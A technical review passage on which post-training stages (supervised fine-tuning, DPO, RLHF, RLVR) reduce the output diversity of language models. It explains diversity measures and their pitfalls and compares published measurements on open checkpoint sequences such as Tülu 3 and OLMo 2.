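# Where output diversity is lost in post-training: measurements on openly released checkpoints

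## Open checkpoint sequences and how their diversity is measured

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a token (a word or a piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Output diversity is how much these responses differ. It usually falls during post-training, when developers turn a raw model into an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes two problems this causes. Techniques that ask a model the same question many times and keep the best or most common answer gain little if the answers are all alike. On creative or contested requests, a model with low output diversity also risks giving everyone the same style or view.

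Post-training runs in stages, and some developers publish the model saved after each one, called a checkpoint. These checkpoints, each trained from the one before, form a checkpoint sequence. Anyone can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see at which stages the outputs become less diverse. Some researchers who have done this find most of the loss in preference training, others find it in supervised fine-tuning, and others hold that it occurs at whichever stage introduces the narrowest training data.

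### What each stage trains on

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, most of it from the web, and produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. Preference training uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use those judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. The language model then generates responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no comparisons, because a program checks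 each response and rewards it only if it passes. For the prompt "What is 12 × 7?", the SFT data would contain a worked answer, the preference data a clear answer and a muddled one, and the RLVR data only the number 84.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, set out the two preference objectives side by side. RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

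where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model as it stood when the stage began. The KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. DPO pursues the same goal from stored pairs, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

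with $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression grows as the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model did.

Neither formula contains a term for diversity. The reward scores one response at a time, so a model could maximize it by always giving the top-scoring response, and only the KL term counteracts this. SFT fits the model to the spread of its examples, which may be wide or narrow, so it doesn't inherently favor a single answer.

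Stages with the same name can also differ in procedure. Lambert and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each log-probability by the length of the response, to counter the bias toward long answers common in preference data. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, kept the KL penalty in the RLVR stage of OLMo 2, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For its successor, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, dropped the penalty to allow larger changes to the model. Their final stage also goes beyond verifiable rewards. About a fifth of the prompts in the reinforcement learning set for their reasoning model are general chat, where another language model grades the response between 0 and 1, so findings about "RLVR" in Olmo 3 partly reflect training against a judge.

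### The released sequences

Most of the sequences are easy to obtain. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training, lists checkpoints by stage for Zephyr, Tülu 2, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. These were downloaded from Hugging Face in September and October 2026. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation in language models, uses 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, with a base model, an SFT model and a preference-trained or otherwise aligned model from each. The lineages include Zephyr, Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and two that are less studied, SmolLM2 and InternLM2.

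| Family | Base model | Stages published | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Llama 2 | Base, chat | Mainly human-written demonstrations | Human comparisons of model responses |
| Zephyr-7B-β (Hugging Face) | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Base, SFT, DPO | UltraChat, dialogues written by ChatGPT | UltraFeedback, responses from many models with ratings by GPT-4 |
| Tülu 2 | Llama 2 | Base, SFT, DPO | Tülu 2 mix of public human-written and model-written examples | UltraFeedback |
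| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | 939,344 prompts, with responses from people and strong models | 271,409 pairs (8B) or 334,302 (70B), with ratings by GPT-4o |
| OLMo 7B 0724 | OLMo 7B 0724 | Base, SFT, Instruct (DPO) | Tülu 2 mix | UltraFeedback, cleaned |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo 2 | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | 939,104 prompts (7B, 13B) or 866,138 (1B, 32B), adapted from Tülu 3 | 366,700 prompts (7B) or 377,700 (13B), responses from 20 models, ratings by GPT-4o |
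| Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 | Base, SFT, DPO, RL | About 2.3 million reasoning traces from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 200,000 pairs, Qwen 3 32B (chosen) against Qwen 3 0.6B (rejected) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3, by way of Think-SFT | SFT, DPO, RL | About 2.2 million examples from several sources, without reasoning traces | About 260,000 pairs, including multi-turn and GPT-judged ones |
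| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Olmo 3 | Base, RL | None | None |

The labels 7B, 8B and so on give the number of parameters in billions.

For Llama 2, Meta released a base model and a chat model but no SFT checkpoint between them, so we cannot tell how much of any difference in diversity comes from SFT and how much from RLHF. Tülu 2 partly fills this gap because it starts from the same base model and has a published SFT stage, but its post-training data differ from Meta's.

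The families are also less independent than the number of rows suggests. Walsh and colleagues based OLMo 2's post-training on the Tülu 3 recipe, adapting its data and using the same style of GPT-4o ratings. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and OLMo 7B 0724 share a preference dataset. If Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 lose diversity at the same stage, that is closer to one result on two base models than to two independent results.

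OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 were trained on instruction data before their base checkpoints, so these are not base models in the strict sense of having had no training to follow instructions. Walsh and colleagues put a 17-billion-token collection of instruction data into the pool for OLMo 2's mid-training, the last part of pretraining, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added instruction data and reasoning traces at the same point in Olmo 3. Any narrowing those examples cause happens before the base checkpoint, so comparisons along the sequence can't detect it.

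Each published checkpoint also comes from a single training run that its developers picked for its benchmark scores. Lambert and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model from several random seeds and released the best single run, and Walsh and colleagues began RLVR from their highest-scoring DPO checkpoints. The sequences therefore show one selected run per stage and don't measure how much a rerun would differ. Method and data also change together between stages. In these recipes, DPO always follows SFT and brings new response pairs, although roughly half of the pairs for Tülu 3 8B reuse prompts from its SFT stage. A drop in diversity at the DPO checkpoint may come from the objective, the pairs, or the SFT model that DPO started from.

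### Sampling and scoring a checkpoint

All the studies fix a set of prompts, draw K responses to each prompt from every checkpoint, score each set of responses for diversity, and compare the scores of neighbouring training stages. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, used 15 tasks, from summarization to story writing, with K = 16 and 500 prompts for most tasks. They removed the Think models' reasoning traces before scoring, so their scores cover only the final answers.

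Sampling settings, mainly temperature, affect diversity scores even without any post-training. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution at every token, and one above 1 flattens it. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, which turns an 80/20 choice between two tokens into roughly 91/9. They also drew only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0, so using the same lower temperature across models makes the comparison fair in one sense but makes the base model's outputs less varied than usual. The chat template, which marks a prompt as a turn in a conversation, can also lower diversity by itself, and base models normally run without one.

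Studies also differ in which responses they pool. Per-prompt diversity is how much repeated responses to one prompt differ, and across-prompt diversity is how much the pooled responses to many prompts vary. A model can have one without the other. A model that gives a different answer to each of a thousand questions, but repeats that answer whenever the question is asked again, has no per-prompt diversity but plenty across prompts. A model that answers every request for a story with one of the same ten plots, chosen at random, looks varied on any single prompt but repetitive over the whole set. All the scores in Karouzos and colleagues' work are per-prompt scores, averaged over prompts.

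**Mean pairwise embedding distance** is the commonest measure of semantic diversity, meaning difference in sense and not in wording. An embedding model turns each response into a vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ in such a way that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Write $\theta_{ij}$ for the angle between the vectors of responses $i$ and $j$, and $N$ for the number of pairs, which is 120 when K = 16. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

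$$D = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\cos\theta_{ij}$$

This measure is 0 when the embeddings of all responses point in the same direction and 1 when their average similarity is zero. Karouzos and colleagues call it SBERT, after the family of embedding models they used.

The **Vendi Score**, which they take from Friedman and Dieng, starts from the same similarities but returns an effective number of different responses. Put the cosine similarities into a K × K matrix, divide it by K, and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which then add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

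$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

Four identical responses give a single eigenvalue of 1, an entropy of zero and a score of 1. Two identical pairs with nothing in common give two eigenvalues of ½ and a score of 2. Four unrelated responses give four eigenvalues of ¼ and a score of 4. The two measures order these cases in the same way but space them differently:

| Four responses | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
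|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

Percentage losses in Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance are not comparable, because the Vendi Score has a minimum of 1 and the distance has a minimum of 0. For the Olmo 3 base model, Karouzos and colleagues found a mean pairwise distance of 0.32 and a Vendi Score of about 3.4 out of a possible 16. If all responses from a later checkpoint were identical, the distance would fall by 100% but the Vendi Score by only about 71%.

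Embeddings depend strongly on topic, so two answers that discuss the same policy and reach opposite verdicts may have similar embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues therefore add a measure of **logical diversity**. For each pair of responses, a classifier estimates the probability that one entails the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. The score is 1 minus the average difference between the two (entailment minus contradiction). A score of 0 means the responses entail one another, 1 means they are neutral on balance, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments.

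**Lexical diversity**, difference in wording, usually means counting distinct n-grams, runs of n successive tokens. A plain ratio of distinct n-grams to all n-grams punishes length, because longer texts repeat themselves more. **Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams** (EAD) tries to correct for this. It divides the number of distinct n-grams, U, by the number that would turn up if someone drew the same total, T, at random from a vocabulary of size V:

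$$\mathrm{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

Suppose a language has ten words. A ten-word text with six distinct words has a plain ratio of distinct words to total words of 0.60, and a twenty-word text with eight distinct words has a ratio of 0.40. Their adjusted scores for single words are nearly equal, at 0.92 and 0.91. Karouzos and colleagues average the adjusted score over n-gram lengths from 1 to 5.

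The correction is much smaller at realistic sizes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and sixteen responses of 250 tokens each, random draws would produce about 3,920 distinct tokens out of 4,000, so the adjustment changes the plain ratio by only 2%. Ordinary prose repeats common words far more often than random draws would. When one checkpoint writes much longer responses than an adjacent one, a difference in EAD may still be largely due to length.

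The **single-cluster rate** suits questions with short answers. The researcher groups the K sampled answers to each question by meaning and reports the share of questions whose answers all fall into one group. Unlike the other measures, it rises as diversity falls. It also depends heavily on K, because a single different answer removes a question from the count. If a model gives the same answer 95% of the time, four samples will all agree about 81% of the time, and ten samples about 60%. Rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same K and the same standard for deciding whether answers have the same meaning.

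Measures of across-prompt diversity often compare model output with human writing. **Recall** is the share of human texts that fall within the range of the model's output. In the usual version, the researcher embeds both collections, draws a neighbourhood around each model text that extends to the nearest other model texts, and counts the human texts that fall inside at least one neighbourhood. Low recall means that people write kinds of text that the model does not. **Precision** is the share of model texts that fall within the range of the human writing, and is a rough measure of quality.

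**MAUVE** summarizes the difference between human and model texts as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two distributions match. It groups the embedded texts of both collections into clusters and compares how often human and model texts fall into each. The score falls when a model leaves out things that people write and also when it writes things that they would not, so a drop after a training stage can mean less variety, worse text, or fluent text in a register that the human sample lacks. Recall separates these causes better. Neither measure shows whether repeated answers to one prompt have become alike, so studies that use them can disagree with studies that use pairwise distance about the same stage without either being wrong.

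### Two ways to express a stage's loss

Suppose a base model scores 100 on some measure, its SFT checkpoint 60 and its DPO checkpoint 36. SFT has removed 40 points and DPO 24. Dividing each loss by the base model's score gives its **share of base**, which is 40% for SFT and 24% for DPO and makes SFT look like the main cause. Dividing each loss by the score of the checkpoint that the stage started from gives its **share of input**, which is 40% for both stages (40 of 100 for SFT and 24 of 60 for DPO).

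If $D_0$ is the base score and $D_i$ is the score after stage $i$, the first figure is $(D_{i-1}-D_i)/D_0$ and the second is $(D_{i-1}-D_i)/D_{i-1}$. The shares of base add up to the total loss, here 40% + 24% = 64%. The shares of input compound, so two stages that each keep 60% of their input leave 36% of the base score. If a stage increases diversity, both figures are negative.

For a user of the finished model, loss as a share of base shows which stage removed the most variety. Loss as a share of input is the better guide to how strongly a stage narrows whatever reaches it, since a late stage cannot remove variety that is already gone. The two measures can rank stages differently. If the DPO checkpoint in the example had scored 30, DPO would have removed fewer points than SFT (30 against 40) but a larger share of its input (50% against 40%).

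Karouzos and colleagues report the diversity lost at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity. Converting these figures to shares of each stage's input takes care with Olmo 3 Instruct, because its SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, not the base model. Shares of input can also mislead when little diversity is left. If SFT lowers a score from 100 to 5 and DPO then lowers it to 4, DPO has removed 20% of its input, but the one-point difference may be only sampling noise.

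## The view that preference training does most of the narrowing

In some measurements, diversity falls sharply at RLHF or DPO, which supports the view that preference training causes most of the loss. A derivation from the training objective also supports this view by explaining why such a fall is likely. The measurements came before the derivation, from researchers who trained their own models and compared them before and after RLHF.

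### SFT against RLHF

Studies from 2021 and 2022 had already found less varied output after RLHF in particular settings, using a measure of overlapping word sequences. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested the effect more thoroughly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, one of Meta's first-generation open models, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and trained the fine-tuned (SFT) model into an RLHF model using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 0.05.

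To measure per-prompt diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries at temperature 1 for each of 500 posts. They scored each set for lexical diversity (EAD), semantic diversity (mean pairwise embedding distance) and logical diversity. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less diverse than the SFT model's on the first two measures, with no meaningful difference on the third. They also measured across-prompt diversity by pooling one summary from each post. The RLHF model again scored lower on the first two measures, but by much less.

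As a control, best-of-16 sampling used the reward model without reinforcement learning. The SFT model wrote 16 summaries, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. On the lexical and semantic measures, these summaries were at least as diverse across prompts as ordinary SFT summaries. Selecting for high reward therefore doesn't by itself explain the RLHF model's loss of diversity across prompts. The control doesn't show what caused the larger loss among outputs for the same prompt.

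The two trends also appeared in OPT, an older family of Meta models, at five sizes. The positive result comes from one task with short outputs. In initial diversity tests on instruction-following models from another project, AlpacaFarm, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures, which suit texts of about a sentence, were the cause, and noted that RLHF models write longer responses, which can distort the scores.

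The bigger limitation is that Kirk and colleagues' diversity comparison starts at the SFT model and leaves out the base model, so their results can't show which stage removed more diversity. Suppose RLHF halves the diversity of an SFT model. If the base model scored 100, the SFT model 40 and the RLHF model 20, SFT removed 60 of the 80 points lost. If the scores were 100, 96 and 48, SFT removed only 4 of the 52 points lost.

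Researchers have sometimes read more into these results than they show. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in slides for *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state that the loss of diversity "does not occur for SFT models", citing Kirk and colleagues and a study of people writing with language models. Kirk and colleagues found that SFT models are more diverse than RLHF models, but this doesn't show that SFT models are as diverse as base models.

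In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) set out to measure diversity at every step of a typical pipeline, using models they trained in a controlled set-up and comparing them with some open-weight models. They distinguished token-level diversity, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, from output diversity, which is how much the finished responses differ. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

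Token-level diversity and output diversity can easily differ. A model that spreads probability across synonyms at every word but always produces the same story has high token-level diversity and low output diversity. If a model instead picks at random between two opening words, each followed by its own fixed story, almost every token is predictable, yet the two outputs are quite different. Researchers who measure next-token probabilities could therefore attribute the loss of diversity to a different stage of the same pipeline than researchers who measure finished texts. The argument that preference training causes most of the narrowing is about finished texts.

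### Stories from the OLMo checkpoints

Comparing a base model with the models trained from it is difficult because a base model doesn't reliably do what a prompt asks. Asked for a story, it may produce repetitive text or something that isn't a story. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, dealt with this by starting the story for the model.

Peeperkorn and colleagues took their prompts from a Reddit forum where one person posts a premise and others write stories from it. The dataset predates the wide use of language models, so the stories are human work. They kept 53 premises that had at least 50 human stories each, giving 2,650 stories for comparison. Every model wrote 50 stories of up to 500 tokens for each premise, each starting from the first 20 tokens of a different human story. They sampled at temperature 1, with the same 95% cut-off on tokens that Karouzos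 and colleagues used.

The first comparison was between base and finished models in five families: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, OLMo 7B 0724 and OLMo 2 7B. Every finished model had significantly lower per-prompt diversity than its base model, as measured by Vendi Score (computed once from embeddings and once from word sequences) and truncated entropy, which measures how widely the embeddings spread. Across prompts, Precision rose and Recall fell, meaning that the finished models' stories resembled human ones more reliably but covered less of what people write.

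For the two OLMo families they then scored each checkpoint:

| Measure | What happened along the sequence |
|---|---|
| Per-prompt diversity (Vendi Scores, truncated entropy) | Fell at SFT and again at DPO |
| Recall, across prompts | Fell much more at DPO than at SFT |
| MAUVE, across prompts | Fell steeply at DPO |
| Effect of RLVR (OLMo 2 only) | Little change |

Peeperkorn and colleagues concluded that DPO is primarily responsible for the gap. This conclusion depends heavily on Recall and MAUVE, because the per-prompt scores alone provide less clear evidence that DPO is the main cause.

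In this experiment, Recall is unusually close to a per-prompt measure. Each model story's neighbourhood extends to its third-nearest model story, and with 50 stories on each premise, the nearest ones will usually share that premise. To score well, a model has to cover the different ways people handled the same premise. But Recall can exaggerate a loss of diversity, because when model stories bunch together, their neighbourhoods also shrink, and a moderate loss can leave many human stories uncovered. A steep fall in Recall at DPO is good evidence that something changed at that stage, but it doesn't mean DPO removed the same proportion of the diversity.

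The finished models' stories stayed well within the range of human writing, as measured by Peeperkorn and colleagues' Precision scores, which is evidence that the fall in MAUVE for those models reflects less variety rather than worse text.

The base model received a completion prompt and the later checkpoints received a chat prompt, so the measured drop in diversity from base to SFT includes the effect of a format change, while the drop from SFT to DPO does not. Peeperkorn and colleagues showed separately that the chat template lowers the diversity of finished models. If anything, then, the format change inflates the drop attributed to SFT, and correcting for it would strengthen the evidence that DPO causes most of the narrowing.

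The effect of the borrowed openings is less certain. Because each of the 50 stories starts differently, even a model that always writes the same plot can't produce 50 identical texts. This keeps the per-prompt scores above a minimum and may hide some of the loss at the later stages. The experiment therefore measures how much a model varies its continuations of 50 different openings, which is easier than varying its answers to one fixed request.

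These results cover one kind of writing and two 7B models, and other measurements of the same OLMo 2 checkpoints show a larger loss of diversity during SFT than during preference training. Peeperkorn and colleagues also attribute the drop to training on human preferences, but most of the judgements in the OLMo preference data came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o. If preference training narrowed these models, it did so largely by training them on another language model's preferences.

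The small effect of RLVR needs a similar qualification. Training on mathematics may not affect story writing, or DPO may have left little diversity for RLVR to remove. Peeperkorn and colleagues raise a version of the second possibility, that it may be too late for the model to adjust much after DPO.

RLVR's mild effect on OLMo 2 was measured on stories, but the narrowing is easy to find on the kind of question that RLVR trains. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base both gave fewer different answers per question during reinforcement learning than the starting models gave in the same number of samples. It also reports this loss on questions that the model had not yet answered correctly and so had earned no reward for.

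### What the preference objective rewards

Writing out the KL penalty in the RLHF objective puts the reward and the penalty inside one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution that multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

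Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

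For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the constant cancels and the odds between them become

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two responses earn the same reward, the objective leaves their relative odds unchanged, but it magnifies small differences in reward. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20, which turns an even split into 95/5.

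Slocum and colleagues apply this result to cases where people disagree. Reward models normally treat the difference between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. If 80% of people prefer $a$, those odds are 4 to 1, and the optimum multiplies the reference odds by $4^{1/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, that is $4^{10}$, or about a million. A model that initially gave both responses equal probability would then produce $a$ more than 99.999% of the time, even though 20% of people prefer the other response.

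The derivation describes the end point of perfect training, which a real run may not reach. In theory, a larger β should preserve more of the SFT model's diversity, but when Kirk and colleagues raised β, per-prompt diversity fell. The derivation gives a reason to expect narrowing, but it doesn't reliably predict how much narrowing a particular run will cause, or even how that amount will change with β.

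Changing the objective is a more direct test. The KL penalty combines the entropy of the model's output with how improbable that output is under the reference model. Soft preference learning, a method from Slocum and colleagues, weights the two separately, so a developer can reward variety without letting the model drift further from the reference. If the objective causes the narrowing, separate weights should reduce it.

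*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) compares several training methods on Llama and Qwen models. RLHF reduced diversity in most settings, and soft preference learning usually preserved more of it than RLHF did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, soft preference learning gave the lowest diversity of all the methods, and on two Llama models it produced worse output than the starting model. The Llama models had already been through post-training, so these results show the effect of additional preference training, not how that effect compares with a first SFT stage.

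### A preference for typical text

In the basic derivation, answers with equal rewards keep the same relative odds they had in the reference model. The derivation therefore has trouble explaining why repetition is most obvious on requests with many equally good answers. For example, there are many equally good jokes about cars, but *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that five separate requests for one all produced the same pun about a flat tyre and a fork in the road.

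Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that raters don't treat equally good responses as tied. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency that psychologists have documented in several forms. Zhang and colleagues call its effect on preference data typicality bias, and measure how typical a response is by the probability that a base model assigns to it. Their reward has two main parts:

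$$r(x,y)=m(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The first, $m$, is the response's real merit, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto e^{m(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

The power γ is 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes it greater than 1, which raises the probability of already likely responses and lowers the rest, unless all responses are equally likely. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3. If two responses have equal merit and the reference model splits 60/40 between them, the new odds are $0.6^3$ to $0.4^3$, or about 77/23. The favourite gains more when there are more options. If one joke has a probability of 20% and eight others have 10% each, cubing and rescaling raises the first joke to 50% and cuts each of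 the others to about 6%.

The derivation uses one reference model for two jobs. It sets the standard of typicality, which Zhang and colleagues measure with a base model, and it is also the model from which the KL penalty discourages drift, which in practice is normally the SFT model. Keeping the two apart gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto e^{m(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

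Preference training now sharpens the distribution only if the base and SFT models give high probability to broadly the same responses. Suppose the base model splits 60/40 between two responses of equal merit, SFT has reversed this to 40/60, and α equals β. The optimum is an even split, which is more diverse than what SFT produced. How much preference training narrows a model therefore depends partly on what SFT did first.

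### Evidence for the bias

To test whether raters favour typical text, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Increasing the difference in typicality from one standard deviation below its average to one above raised a response's chance of receiving the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, α was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

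They then tested five smaller base models on four more preference datasets, sampling 2,500 pairs from each. The base models gave the preferred response the higher probability 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 rated the responses in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters, which matters for the OLMo and Tülu models.

The second test doesn't control for quality, so some of the preferred responses may have been better. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or organization, and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. α may therefore partly measure real differences in quality.

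There is also a gap between the α that Zhang and colleagues measured and the α in their derivation. They estimated it from the *average* log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the *whole* response. For a response of T tokens, the average is the total divided by T, so under the standard objective the power becomes

$$\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta T}$$

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is about 1.03 for 200-token responses, which moves a 60/40 split to 60.3/39.7. For ten-token responses, γ is 1.57 and the split becomes 65/35. On these figures, typicality bias could noticeably narrow the range of one-line jokes while barely affecting poems or stories.

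In the length-normalized DPO that Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3, T cancels, and the power returns to 1 + α/β among responses of equal length. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that the bias exists, but whether it is strong enough to explain the loss of diversity in a particular model depends on response length, the version of the objective and β.

### The Tülu 3 checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues also measured what happens along a released checkpoint sequence, Tülu 3 70B. The task was to continue a poem from a given opening line. In their creative-writing experiments they drew 30 responses per prompt, at temperature 0.7, and scored them by mean pairwise embedding distance, expressed as a percentage. These are the scores when the prompt simply asks for one poem at a time:

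| Checkpoint | Diversity | Points lost | Share of base | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.4% | | | |
| SFT | 20.8% | 24.6 | 54% | 54% |
| DPO | 10.8% | 10.0 | 22% | 48% |

SFT removed more diversity than DPO by either calculation, and accounts for 71% of the total loss up to the DPO checkpoint. DPO also narrowed the output substantially, removing almost half of the diversity left after SFT. These figures don't support the claim that preference training does most of the narrowing, even though they come from a paper by Zhang and colleagues that gives preference data a central role in the problem. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that SFT can reduce diversity before preference training begins.

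The ranking depends on the base model's score, which is the hardest of the three to measure fairly. If the base model sometimes wandered off the task, its 45.4% would include variety that isn't useful. Correcting the score to about 40%, a drop of five or six points, would mean that SFT and DPO each removed the same share of the diversity they started with. For DPO to match SFT in percentage points lost, the corrected score would have to be 30.8%.

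Verbalized sampling, the technique the paper is named after, asks the model for several responses at once, with an estimated probability for each. With this prompt, diversity stayed at around 30% across the post-training checkpoints. Most of the loss at DPO disappeared, but diversity remained about 15 points below the base model's score from SFT onwards.

Part of the benefit could come from writing several poems in one reply, since the model can avoid repeating earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately by asking for a list of poems without probabilities, and by asking for another poem in each turn of a conversation. Diversity still fell over the stages with both prompts. At least for poems, then, DPO seems to have changed what Tülu 3 writes in response to a plain request more than it changed the range of poems the model can produce.

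## The view that supervised fine-tuning does most of the narrowing

SFT accounted for 71% of the diversity Tülu 3 had lost on poems by the end of DPO. The idea that supervised training might be the larger cause predates that measurement and grew out of a mistaken belief about how OpenAI had trained one of its GPT-3 models.

### OpenAI's supervised and RLHF models

The online post *Mysteries of mode collapse* described how text-davinci-002 converged on a single answer when many were acceptable. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. The post linked this behaviour to RLHF, but OpenAI later revealed that it had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples.

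Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, followed this up in 2023 with a post titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and with code-davinci-002, the base model of both. They measured next-token entropy, mostly on requests for a random number. The RLHF model didn't settle on 97, and the base model's entropy wasn't consistently higher than the trained models' across four prompts.

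The Conjecture researchers thought the KL penalty was one reason for this, because it limits how far entropy can fall during RLHF and ordinary SFT has no equivalent. But the penalty normally measures drift from the SFT model, so it can only preserve diversity that remains after SFT.

Some readers who had used both models disagreed. One found that text-davinci-003's poems all sounded like greeting cards, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms. The same reader suggested that next-token entropy misses this kind of repetition because it is measured one token at a time. The supervised training data also consisted of highly rated samples, so preferences had already shaped it. The comparison is good evidence that a model can collapse on some prompts without reinforcement learning, but it covers only a handful of prompts on closed models, which isn't enough to establish which stage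 usually removes more diversity.

### The OLMo 2 7B checkpoints

Three years later, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) ran a much better test in *I've Seen How This Goes*. They sampled the base, SFT, DPO and final RLVR checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on 200 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of requests with many good answers. They generated 10 responses of up to 100 tokens per prompt from each checkpoint, at temperature 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens.

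They scored the responses with a new measure that relies on a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, as a reader. If ten responses are varied, reading nine of them should hardly help the reader predict the tenth. If they are near copies, the tenth should be easy to predict. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the reader the prompt and one response, and compute how surprising the response is. Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Call the average over all ten responses $\bar h$.
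2. Put the ten responses in random order after the prompt, and compute how surprising the last one is to a reader that has seen the other nine.
3. Repeat this for 25 random orders and average the results. Call this $a_{10}$.
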